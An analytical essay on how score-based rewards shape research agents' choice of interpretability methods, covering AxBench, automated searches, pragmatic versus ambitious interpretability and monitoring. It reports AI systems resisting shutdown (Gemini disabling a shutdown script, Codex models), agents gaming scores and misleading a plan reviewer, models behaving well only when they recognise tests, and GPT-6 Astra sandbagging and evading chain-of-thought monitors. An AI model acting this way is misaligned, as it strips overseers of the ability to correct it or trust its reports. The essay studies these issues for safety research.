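The tasks require predictions about the target model. One is to estimate how well the model could do on a test with an optimised prompt. Another is to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most. A third is to find the first token of an answer at which the model is more than 90% confident of its conclusion. Brute force can settle each question with a lot of compute, so the answers are checkable, and knowledge of the model's structure might give them with less. According to the proposal, about 25 such tasks should be enough, and the set should avoid tasks that a language model has to grade, because the research agent would end up exploiting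 the grader's biases.

The proposal counts internal methods as interpretability only if they improve on behavioural ones, and the reward matches this definition because methods that bring no improvement earn nothing. A linear probe trained for a single task should earn little because the research agent doesn't know the tasks in advance. A probe for something general, such as the model's confidence, could still help with several tasks.

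The proposal gives a 15% chance that purely behavioural methods would beat interpretability on every reward tried, and a 25% chance that agents would produce a collection of task-specific tools that offer people no systematic insight. In total, it gives a 40% chance that the reward would work as designed without people understanding models much better. It assigns 35% to a partial but useful account of the model's structure, 5% to a complete one, and the remaining 20% to other outcomes.

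One commenter agrees that the scheme could automate some kind of research but doubts that it would be interpretability research, because the reward doesn't require a person to understand v. The reply was that the result may not be an interpretability method in today's sense, but the method must still work on the model's weights, and the second agent must be able to use v without special training. Another commenter wants someone to check that higher scores come with better human understanding, which the reward doesn't measure.

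The comments also exposed a gap in the design. As first written, the second agent had no access to the target model. The reply calls this an oversight and suggests allowing a limited number of queries. The limit matters because with unlimited queries the second agent can often find the answer by trial and error, in which case v can only save time.

### What the AxBench scores would reward

The average steering scores from AxBench, which run from 0 to 2, show how much a research agent's choice depends on the rules. An agent maximizing reward would choose as follows.

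| Rule | Reward | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | the score | prompting (0.894) |
| No prompting or fine-tuning | the score | ReFT-r1 (0.543) |
| Internal methods, paid only for gains over prompting | score − 0.894, or 0 if that is negative | none, since they all earn 0 |

An agent free to use any method would get more than five times as much reward from prompting as from the autoencoder, which scored 0.165. If prompting and fine-tuning were banned, the autoencoder would still score below ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means (0.239). ReFT-r1 learns its direction from labelled examples, and an agent can collect the reward without finding out what that direction represents.

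A ban on changing the model's weights would still allow LoReFT, which AxBench counts as fine-tuning, because LoReFT edits only activations. An agent under that ban could submit it and score 0.741.

The third rule looks like the fairest test of whether internals add anything, but it gives no reward until the score exceeds 0.894. An agent that doubled the autoencoder's score to 0.33 would still receive zero. At least one internal method can exceed the threshold, since the edit in *Steer Like the LLM* outscored prompting on some of the AxBench concepts, but a reward that stays at zero until then cannot guide an agent towards that method.

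If rewards can be negative, the methods again earn different amounts, with −0.351 for ReFT-r1 and −0.729 for the autoencoder. But subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order, so ReFT-r1 still ranks first. If the agent may also submit an ordinary prompt, it should do so, because that earns 0, the highest reward of the three.

One could instead reward gains on each concept separately and ignore losses. Counting ties as half, prompting won 94.5% of its comparisons with the autoencoder, so the autoencoder did better on at most 5.5% of concepts and would receive a small reward for those. However, each concept's score comes from only five instructions, so this rule would also reward lucky results.

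The 2025 proposal avoids part of this problem because its second agent can use a prompt and v together, so an internal method only has to add something to prompting rather than replace it. The AxBench averages are for methods used on their own, so they don't show whether adding a latent to a good prompt would improve results.

### Rewards that leave room for internal methods

A designer who wants agents to study internals could pick tasks on which behavioural methods fail, such as those using Pando's misleading models, which give false reasons for their decisions. But researchers have to plant the behaviour to know the right answer, and Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method strongly affects how easy a planted behaviour is to find. An agent could therefore earn the reward by learning to recognise the traces of one training recipe. It's also hard to be sure that behavioural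 methods fail. On Pando's misleading models, a vote among simple decision trees did about as well as the best internal method.

Rewarding saved time can favour internal methods even where prompting eventually finds the answer. Say a behavioural method uses 1,000 units of computing power per task, and the same work takes 100 units with v. Over 20 tasks, v saves 18,000 units. If producing v took 50,000 units, the agent has used 32,000 more than it saved, yet the proposal's formula still rewards it for saving 18,000. That may be reasonable if people will use v on thousands of later tasks.

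It also gives the research agent a reason to shift work into the part that isn't counted. The agent could ask the model millions of questions and store the replies in v. The second agent would then look up answers instead of computing them, and v would contain no account of the model's internals. Keeping the tasks secret helps only if the research agent can't guess roughly what they will be. The proposal mentions penalising long descriptions as a possible remedy, since a table of millions of answers is much longer than a compact account of how the model produces them.

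Limiting access is a more direct approach. If the investigator may see only ten of the model's decisions, as in Pando, the weights contain much information that the ten cases do not. But anyone with the weights can run the model. An agent could take the activations for a white car, replace the part that represents "white" with the one for "black", and read off the new decision. This is formally an internal method, but it comes close to querying the model about a black car, which the rules forbid. Somebody has to decide which internal methods to allow and then enforce that decision. Developers can also query their own models as often as they like, so skill at working from ten cases may be of little use to them.

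Weak baselines need a different remedy. A rival agent could get the same time and money to improve the behavioural method, with the interpretability agent rewarded only for the difference between their scores. This would have caught several cases in which researchers found a strong simple baseline only after publishing a success. But it also rewards the interpretability agent for weakening its rival, for example by posting misleading entries on a shared results board. If both agents are copies of one model, they might also settle on a weak baseline. Rewarding the rival for its own score gives it a reason to work hard, but its baseline may then reduce the interpretability agent's reward to zero, as prompting does in the AxBench example.

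The proposal describes a related contest in which one side alters a model so that it deliberately does badly on certain inputs, and the other side uses internal methods to undo the damage. The task gets harder as both sides improve, which keeps some reward available. But the first side could still win with changes that would never arise in ordinary training, and the second would become expert at undoing those changes.

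All these designs need known correct answers to score against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that both people and agents can miss systematic errors in them. Changing the baseline or the reward doesn't help with such tasks, because the score may be wrong.

### An agent improves an investigator

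Zhong and colleagues' search comes closest to testing what an agent does when it is rewarded for task success. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the program that investigates Pando's models. Claude Code tried 78 variants over about 25.5 hours, which cost about $600 in language model fees. It developed them only on the car-buying models that give no explanations.

The first version, which combined ordinary gradients with asking the model for a reason, predicted 78.0% of decisions correctly. These are the main changes that Claude Code kept, though Zhong and colleagues give separate gains for only some of them.

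| Time | Change | Type | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | relevance patching (RelP) in place of ordinary gradients | internal method | 0.8 |
| 52 min | comparison of each field's values in "yes" and "no" cases | formatting | 0.7 |
| 3 h 44 min | simple candidate rules for the fields with the highest scores | rules, guided by internal scores | not given |
| 7 h 21 min | five-step instructions that end with a check against all ten cases | prompt | not given |
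| 7 h 56 min | advice to start with one or two fields | prompt | 0.6 |
| 14 h 41 min | naming the top field when asking the model for its reason | prompt, guided by internal scores | not given |
| 21 h 21 min | only the top four fields shown, and shorter reasons | formatting | not given |

The final version reached 83.4%, a gain of 5.4 points. RelP contributed 0.8 points, about 15% of the gain, so by this measure most of the improvement came from prompts, rules and formatting. RelP's share was larger in a separate comparison on the car models, where ordinary gradients alone scored 76.8%, RelP alone 80.7% and the final version 82.7%. The switch to RelP accounts for 3.9 of those 5.9 points. RelP may have added less in the search because the first version there already asked the models for reasons. The margins of error in the car-model comparison are between three and four points, so neither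 split is precise.

Noise was a problem throughout. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another. Claude Code noticed this itself, switched to a test with 40 models and eventually ran that test several times for each variant. The final version beat RelP by 1.4 points on the other two scenarios and by 0.8 points on models that give false explanations. Both gains are within the margins of error.

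Claude Code tried and discarded more than 45 other variants, including autoencoder latents, attention weights, probing classifiers and the logit lens. After the researchers encouraged it to look for ground-breaking ideas, it spent about four and a half hours testing latents, attention weights, hidden states and probes, all of which lowered the score. The agent therefore dropped autoencoders because they didn't help and kept using gradients, which did.

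The search favoured internal methods because the starting program already contained gradients and the rules banned new questions to the models. At one point Claude Code proposed changing the values in some of the cases to see how the decisions changed, and the researchers told it that this was forbidden. This behavioural method is probably very good for finding which fields matter, and without the ban the agent might have needed gradients much less. Even with the ban, one of the most useful additions, the candidate rules, resembles the decision-tree vote, which needs no access to internals.

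The researchers also intervened more than the word "automated" implies. Most of their 22 messages dealt with setup and keeping the process running. Claude Code thought of the candidate rules itself, but it did so just after the researchers suggested trying more radical approaches.

Kramár and colleagues' automated search at Google optimized only for a low error rate, and it also ended with a probe, which reads a model's activations. So agents that work towards a score don't necessarily abandon activations, but the score gives them little incentive to make the result understandable.

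### Which methods Anthropic's agents chose

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider choice of methods. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours, they read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model with each method for about 30 minutes and received a score.

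For each safety benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents' total score is the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 0.2, the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05, while an ordinary average would give 0.28. This discourages agents from concentrating on one benchmark. In a separate test, agents that worked on a single benchmark found nothing that carried over to new ones.

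Across 1,601 proposed methods, the agents mostly settled on standard training techniques. Against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on better answers it had written itself. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that affects whether the model refuses a request. These edits change the model's internals and rely on a finding that human interpretability researchers published in 2024.

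The choices fit the prediction that agents rewarded for a score will use whatever raises it. On jailbreaks and on models that conceal uncertainty, for example, the agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it did better. But the rules favoured training, because every method had to produce new model weights. An agent could use activations to choose training data or build an edit into the weights, but it could not submit a probe that monitors the model or a vector added while the model runs. Chen and colleagues later let Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but restricted it further, to creating training data.

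Habit may influence agents' choice of methods as much as reward does. Chen and colleagues attribute the similarity of the agents' methods to the dominant literature on each failure. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The new methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A similar requirement could make agents try internal methods for longer than the score alone would justify, though requiring novelty does not in itself favour any particular kind of method.

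The study also shows how agents exploit a score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, some of which involved more than one kind. In 26, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a better result by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approves its plans. None of the 39 cases produced a method that the study reports as its best.

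Repeating runs and keeping the best score would be especially effective if agents were rewarded for small gains over a baseline. If the noise in a score follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs of the same method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true value. With a standard deviation of one point, the apparent gain is about 1.5 points, more than any gain that Zhong and colleagues list for their search. Retesting the winning method on fresh data would remove most of this advantage.

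### When the agent has to choose a latent

The simplest way to keep agents using autoencoders is to allow no other method. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, tax filings and clinical symptom reports. For each concept, an agent had to find and submit the best latent among 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. The agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and see which latents they activated. To find a latent for Portuguese, for example, it might compare Portuguese sentences with English sentences about Portuguese.

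The score is the average of three parts, each of which Tan and colleagues compare with a latent chosen by experts.

| | Expert's latent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, how strongly the latent responds relative to the rest of the dictionary | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation, how well it separates the concept from similar text | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering, how much it brings the concept into the model's answers | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
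| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The activation score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), so the best agent's 92.91 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. Agents are close to the experts at finding latents that detect a concept but far behind at finding ones that steer. This is surely partly because the agents could measure activations but could not try steering before they submitted a latent. Arad and colleagues had already found that few latents are good at both detecting and steering. The experts also had an advantage because some of their latents came from a public set that people already use for steering.

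Agents that rank higher on a general index of AI capability also tended to do better on the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This suggests that better models will make better investigators, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate interpretability. But the benchmark didn't test whether agents would pick an autoencoder if they had the choice, because none could submit a prompt, a probe or a difference-in-means vector.

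The score would have its own weaknesses as a reward. Two of its three parts depend only on which text activates the latent, so an agent could raise the total without getting better at steering. The steering part measures how much the concept appears in the answer, but not damage to the answer, which Tan and colleagues record separately. They limit this problem by testing each latent at a strength chosen to avoid broken text. But a latent that makes the model talk about cats when someone asks for a recipe could still score well, while AxBench would give it zero for ignoring the instruction.

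### Rewarding explanations instead

If rewarding task success leads agents to neglect understanding, one could instead reward explanations that match those of human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) scored an agent this way in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found that a good match can mean very little.

One paper tested an agent on six published studies of circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together carry out a task. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, examined each component, ran experiments on it and described what it does. GPT-5 then matched each description to one from the original study. The agent made 6,382 tool calls and agreed with the experts fairly often. But another system did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one go, without designing any experiments. Training on this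 score would reward an agent for designing experiments it didn't need.

The experts' explanations are also unreliable as an answer key. One study had labelled a component in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent rewarded for agreeing with the experts would get less reward for reporting this correctly.

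Finally, an agent may already know the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published result for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues. Guessing is easier when there are few possible answers. One of the six studies has only two groups of components, so a random choice between their descriptions would be right about half the time. Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that tests whether components with the same described function are interchangeable, which requires no human explanation. They present it as a first step that solves only some of these problems.

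Another option is to test whether an explanation lets its reader predict what a model will do. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used such a test as half of the goal for an automated search. The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invented statistical models for tables of data, and the search scored each model on its accuracy and on how well a language model could answer questions about it from its printed description. For instance, the description might be

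y = 2.98 × x₀ + 1.97 × x₁ + 0.03 × x₂ + 0.01

and the question what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the others are 0. The right answer is 5.97.

The agents found models that were both accurate and readable. The most accurate existing method had an average rank of 0.16 (lower is better), but the language model answered only 17% of the questions about it correctly. One of the new models had a rank of 0.19, and the language model answered 71% of the questions correctly. The agents had no reason to abandon readable models, because readability counted toward their score.

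An agent can cheat by printing the answers to the expected questions. Singh and colleagues told their agents not to, and the 71% comes from 157 of the 200 questions that they held back for a final check. The larger limitation is that these are small models for tabular data, with descriptions short enough to read. Nobody can print a language model with billions of weights this way. The test also uses a language model as the reader, so a description that passes might still mean little to a person.

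### Searching for a high score and training on it

The research agent's own weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments. Claude Code was the same model after 78 variants as before, and its notes on what had failed were used only in that project. Chen and colleagues trained the small target models extensively, but not the agents that proposed the methods. The 2025 proposal would keep the best method found so far and also use the average reward to update the research agent.

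Suppose an agent at first chooses prompting and an autoencoder equally often for steering, and each round of training multiplies the odds of choosing a method by e^reward. With the AxBench scores as rewards, the odds of choosing prompting over the autoencoder grow by a factor of e^(0.894 − 0.165), or about 2.07, each round, and reach nearly 1,500 to 1 after ten rounds. If somebody then releases a much better autoencoder, the agent will hardly ever try it, so it will rarely discover the improvement. A search that starts afresh doesn't carry over this history, but it does inherit whatever preferences the agent picked up from the literature.

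Under the rule that rewards only gains over prompting, both methods in this example earn zero if the agent submits them unchanged. The agent therefore remains equally likely to choose either method however long it trains, and learns neither to avoid autoencoders nor to use them.

Real training would cover many tasks, and an agent that can tell them apart might learn different habits for each. Latents have beaten other methods at finding unexpected patterns in large collections of text. If the training mix included that task, the agent should keep using latents for it while relying on prompts for steering. A mix of only steering and detection would give it no such reason to keep using latents. The risk is that easily scored tasks may dominate because they are the easiest to produce, and they tend to be tasks where someone has already named the concept.

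None of these experiments has trained a research agent on task success and then checked whether it still uses interpretability. A direct test could train two copies of an agent under the same limits on queries and computing power, one on a mix that includes discovery tasks and the other on a mix without them. Both copies would then use the full set of tools on new problems where an internal method is known to work better. If the copy trained without discovery tasks tried internal methods less often and did worse as a result, its training would have taught it to neglect useful methods.

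## Would it matter if research agents dropped interpretability?

If research agents stopped using sparse autoencoders, safety work would probably lose little on tasks where people already know what to look for. It could lose much more if agents stopped studying activations altogether, because the behavioural methods they would use instead are becoming less reliable on the most capable models. Anthropic has already had to edit a model's activations to get a meaningful result from its safety tests, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

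### How much could the agents drop?

The Google DeepMind team sorts research methods by whether they use a model's internals and whether they aim to explain its behaviour.

| | Explaining behaviour | Other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | mechanistic interpretability, such as reading latents to find out why a model lied | "model internals", such as a probe that flags harmful requests |
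| Uses only inputs and outputs | black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | standard machine learning, such as fine-tuning |

The team used to work only on mechanistic interpretability and now works on everything except standard machine learning. Agents rewarded for task success might also move away from mechanistic interpretability, and the consequences depend on which methods they use instead. An agent that replaces an autoencoder with a linear probe still reads activations. An agent that reads the model's written reasoning no longer studies internals but can still produce explanations. An agent that only writes prompts and fine-tunes neither studies internals nor produces explanations.

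### The case that it would not matter

A company that wants to stop a model from deceiving its users needs a method that works, and it doesn't matter to the users whether anyone understands why. Simple methods also take little compute and are easy to check. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now chooses its work in roughly this way and calls the approach pragmatic interpretability. The older aim, to reverse-engineer a network almost completely, is called ambitious interpretability.

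For each project, the team picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. The team then looks for a proxy task that it can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards that goal. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probing, and develops something more complicated only if these fail.

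In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems after being warned that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the script that carried out the shutdown, even when told to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind researchers read the model's reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same clarification.

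Each component added to a method also brings more settings to choose and more places for bugs, which matters most when a company wants to use the method in a product. The team once believed that studying a model's internals was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, but changed its mind after seeing both kinds of evidence mislead.

One critic quoted in *SAE vs. RepE* goes further, calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" after a decade of substantial effort and warning that it may draw resources away from better ideas. It is hard to justify spending computing power on a method that never helps on any task. Google DeepMind makes the weaker claim that ambitious interpretability should remain one bet among several and be judged by its results on tasks.

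The pragmatic case doesn't automatically transfer from researchers to agents, because researchers can change the task when it stops measuring what they care about. The team's example of a bad proxy is a lie detector that catches only lies the model admits to in its reasoning. If the model admits to 95 of the 100 lies in the test set, the detector catches 95% of them, but it catches only 5% of a later model's lies if that model admits to 5 in 100. An agent with a fixed reward has no reason to look for this problem.

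Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is even warier of objective tasks. According to Google DeepMind, he finds them useful for validating a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. His team edited Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it no longer seemed to believe it was being tested, and noticed that it then blackmailed people more often, which suggested that the edit had revealed something. But it would have been a mistake to search for the edit that produced the most blackmail, since some edits might just make the model worse. A research agent rewarded for uncovering misbehaviour would have an incentive to do that search.

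### Failures that nobody has labelled

Rewarding agents on a task requires known right answers, which may not exist for some of the failures that safety researchers fear. For example, a model might give subtly bad advice on questions too hard for people to check. Nobody could collect labelled examples of that advice, so the agents' training tasks would not include this failure, and agents would get no reward for developing a method that could detect it. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from settings like this, where no data isolates the unwanted behaviour.

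The usual reply is that enough effort can create the missing data, and that interpretability also takes a great deal of effort. Researchers have become fairly good at creating such data, as the auditing game with a planted objective shows. Google DeepMind also suggests a way to simulate overseeing a model that is smarter than its overseers: investigators aren't allowed to read the model's answers and can only show them to a weaker model.

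This reply works well for failures that someone can describe in enough detail to plant. It is less convincing when the test has to look real, because capable models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing tests. Some cues are almost impossible to remove from data. For example, a capable model may notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. Szablewski and colleagues also found that planted behaviours can be easier to detect than more realistic ones.

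But a lack of labels is a problem for interpretability too. Someone who finds a latent that seems to represent bad advice still has to show that it responds to bad advice and not to, say, a confident tone, which is very hard without a single confirmed case. Internal methods may therefore help researchers decide where to look, but the result remains a guess until someone finds another way to test it.

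The strongest reason to keep autoencoders in particular is that, unlike probes, they can find concepts nobody thought to label. But other methods that use a model's internals also need few labels. Anthropic computed a vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and an auditor can ask an activation oracle open-ended questions.

For problems that have no good proxy yet, Google DeepMind would usually wait until models are capable enough to exhibit them. Its example is deception by models that reason in vectors instead of words. In December 2025, the team considered this problem extremely important but too uncertain to study productively. Waiting is sensible if a problem first appears in a mild form, but riskier if the first clear case does serious damage or the methods take years to develop.

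### When behaviour becomes less informative

Behavioural methods depend on what a model writes and does, so they can fail if the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The edit by Lindsey's team raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, but only partly solved the problem.

Take a model that misbehaves at a rate m when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then

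observed rate = (1 − r) × m

With m = 8% and no recognition, 1,000 tests would reveal about 80 cases of misbehaviour. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, they would reveal 0.8 on average, and the developer could easily see none. Running 10,000 tests would raise the average to eight, but a later model that recognises 99.9% of them would bring it back to 0.8.

Better test data or fine-tuning often solves this kind of problem, but here realistic data was hard to produce, and the Google DeepMind team could think of no alternative that it expected to outperform steering. The team reports that autoencoders did not outperform steering either, although in 2024 it would have predicted that autoencoders would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. The case is therefore good evidence for working with activations but not for autoencoders.

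The other main source of behavioural evidence is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that described this as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In its *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

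OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says the model is better aligned than its predecessor overall. The results show that Astra could evade the monitors, but they don't show that it tries to in ordinary use or that interpretability would do better. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. These could include methods that examine the model's internals or closer monitoring of its actions.

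Future model designs may make reasoning even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's looped Transformers, which send activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until models reason in steps that people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. If such efforts fail, activations may be the only record of how a model reached a decision.

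The task reward could plausibly lead agents back to interpretability if the failure of behavioural methods lowered their score, because internal methods would then score higher. On a detection task with known answers, for instance, a monitor that misses more attacks gets a lower score, and a better one can replace it. But a failure can also improve the score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised Anthropic's tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour fell to a perfect 0%, so an agent rewarded for a low rate would have had no reason to investigate. Even when a failure does lower the score, an agent that training has taught to avoid internal methods may be slow to try them.

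An internal method can also be worth keeping when it does worse than a behavioural one. Say a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 10% of attacks and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, only 10% × 50% = 5% of attacks get past both, so adding the probe halves the number missed. If the probe misses every attack that the monitor misses, adding it catches no more attacks. An agent rewarded by comparing methods only one at a time would drop the probe in both cases.

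Internal methods have limits here too. In the comments on an essay about ambitious interpretability, one reader points out that training a model against a signal from its internals gives the model an incentive to obscure that signal. Another says that in the worst case an AI might encrypt its thoughts. The first commenter expects a deeper understanding to hold up better, because developers could then correct the cause of a problem instead of just suppressing the signal.

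### Understanding that pays off late

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, wrote that essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after Google DeepMind announced its change of direction. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, and together they can give a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who start using one often discover that they had made wrong assumptions.

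Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He likens using such a method to fixing broken software by changing settings until the problem disappears. Someone who understands the cause is more likely to know which changes to the system would break the fix.

Gao also reports progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it left out a large part of the model. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they do this in small models that they train from scratch to have few connections,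 and even in these models a randomly chosen neuron is much harder to interpret than the ones in the explanations. Gao hopes researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

An agent scored on short-term results would have no reason to pursue ambitious interpretability. Suppose a simple method earns one point per month from the start, while ambitious research earns nothing for ten months and then, if it succeeds, five points per month. After ten months, the simple method has ten points and the research has none. After 20 months, the simple method has 20 points and successful research has 50, so the research has the higher expected score if its chance of success is above 40%. Over 40 months, the required chance falls to about 27%. The decision depends heavily on the time horizon and the chance of success, and nobody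 can estimate that chance well for ambitious interpretability. Gao himself says that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible.

Past research offers some support. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts disputes the claim that the field has produced no improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining image classifiers to find one that outperformed all others on a standard benchmark. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, led to better designs for another type of language model. These examples show that understanding AI systems can improve them, though mostly by making them more capable. They don't show how much other research led nowhere.

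A commenter on the Google DeepMind announcement argues that planning backwards from useful results would have ruled out the greatest discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. That doesn't quite refute the first comment, since most progress could be incremental even if a few unplanned discoveries matter enormously.

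Lindsey's team supervised a more modest example, a project that began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. They arrived at measurable tasks only after that, such as using the direction to make a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a task from the start. It recommends checking after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, whether exploration has led to anything testable, but lets people continue if they have a good reason. A research agent could similarly have part of its time exempt from the score.

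A more direct reply to the argument from long investment is Marks's view that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already. Nanda holds a similar view. In a summary of their 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin writes that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help if other techniques fill the gaps. If both are right, good interpretability research would already score well on a well-chosen set of current tasks, and there would be less need to protect it from being judged by that score.

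This reply is convincing when the aim is to find something. A tool that reveals half of a model's hidden goals is useful because developers can deal with each goal it reveals. The reply is less convincing when the aim is to show that a model has no hidden goal, since the goal might be in the half that the tool misses. A rough understanding could be of little use for that purpose, even if a complete one would be very useful.

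Unfortunately, a complete understanding also looks the least attainable. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that models contain far more detail than any person can take in, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. The commenter used to hope that good approximate arguments would be enough, but is now less optimistic because of effects such as self-repair, where other parts of a model compensate when researchers switch one part off. The commenter adds that if ambitious researchers settle for approximate arguments, it is unclear how their approach differs from the pragmatic one.

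Gao proposes measuring progress by scoring explanations directly. One test replaces a model's real activations with those an explanation predicts and checks how much worse the model performs. Agents could be rewarded on this score without any downstream task. But Gao says the strictest tests so far give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so an agent would learn nothing from them. Weaker tests do produce usable scores, but work by Korznikov and colleagues and by Chanin shows that scores of this general kind can be badly misleading.

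Using both kinds of score at once may not work either. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, Yogesh distinguishes between learning something true about a model and improving a result on a task. Yogesh fears that the task result will crowd out understanding because it is easier to see. Interpretability researchers would then do the extra work of studying internals while competing with methods that skip it, and only research that wins on the task would survive. This concern is about human researchers, but it should apply even more to agents whose reward doesn't include understanding.

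### Explanations as a check on automated research

If agents do most of the research, people still have to decide whether to rely on the results. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. The doctor can only accept or reject the diagnosis unless they can also see how the system reached it, in which case they might notice that it ignored the patient's medication and correct the mistake. Similarly, an explanation could help a person notice that an agent's new lie detector responds to hesitant wording.

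The agenda's proposed standard differs from both the pragmatic and the ambitious one. Its announcement, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, calls an explanation good if an expert in the relevant field can use it to find errors and an automated tool can then edit the model to fix them. An explanation that only sounds plausible would fail this standard, as would a method that improves a score without helping anyone understand what went wrong.

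People might also need to investigate the agents. Nanda describes a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code, perhaps deliberately or perhaps because it was confused. He expects that the company would not respond properly without a rigorous case for what happened and why. A low error rate on a benchmark does not explain why the model added the flaw.

The main argument that it wouldn't matter is that people can check results without an explanation. For example, they can test a lie detector on examples the agent has never seen. Simple methods are also easier to check, because a person can read the code for a linear probe in minutes, while checking an autoencoder means checking its training, its latents and their labels. If agents replaced complicated methods with simple ones, their research might become easier to supervise.

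Testing is less reassuring when the failure is rare or when the agent helped design the test. But explanations don't have to come from a model's internals. The Google DeepMind researchers explained Gemini's resistance to being shut down by reading its reasoning and changing the prompt. However, written reasoning can misrepresent what a model is doing, as the *Automated interp Research Agenda* warns, and Astra's results suggest it may also become less informative.

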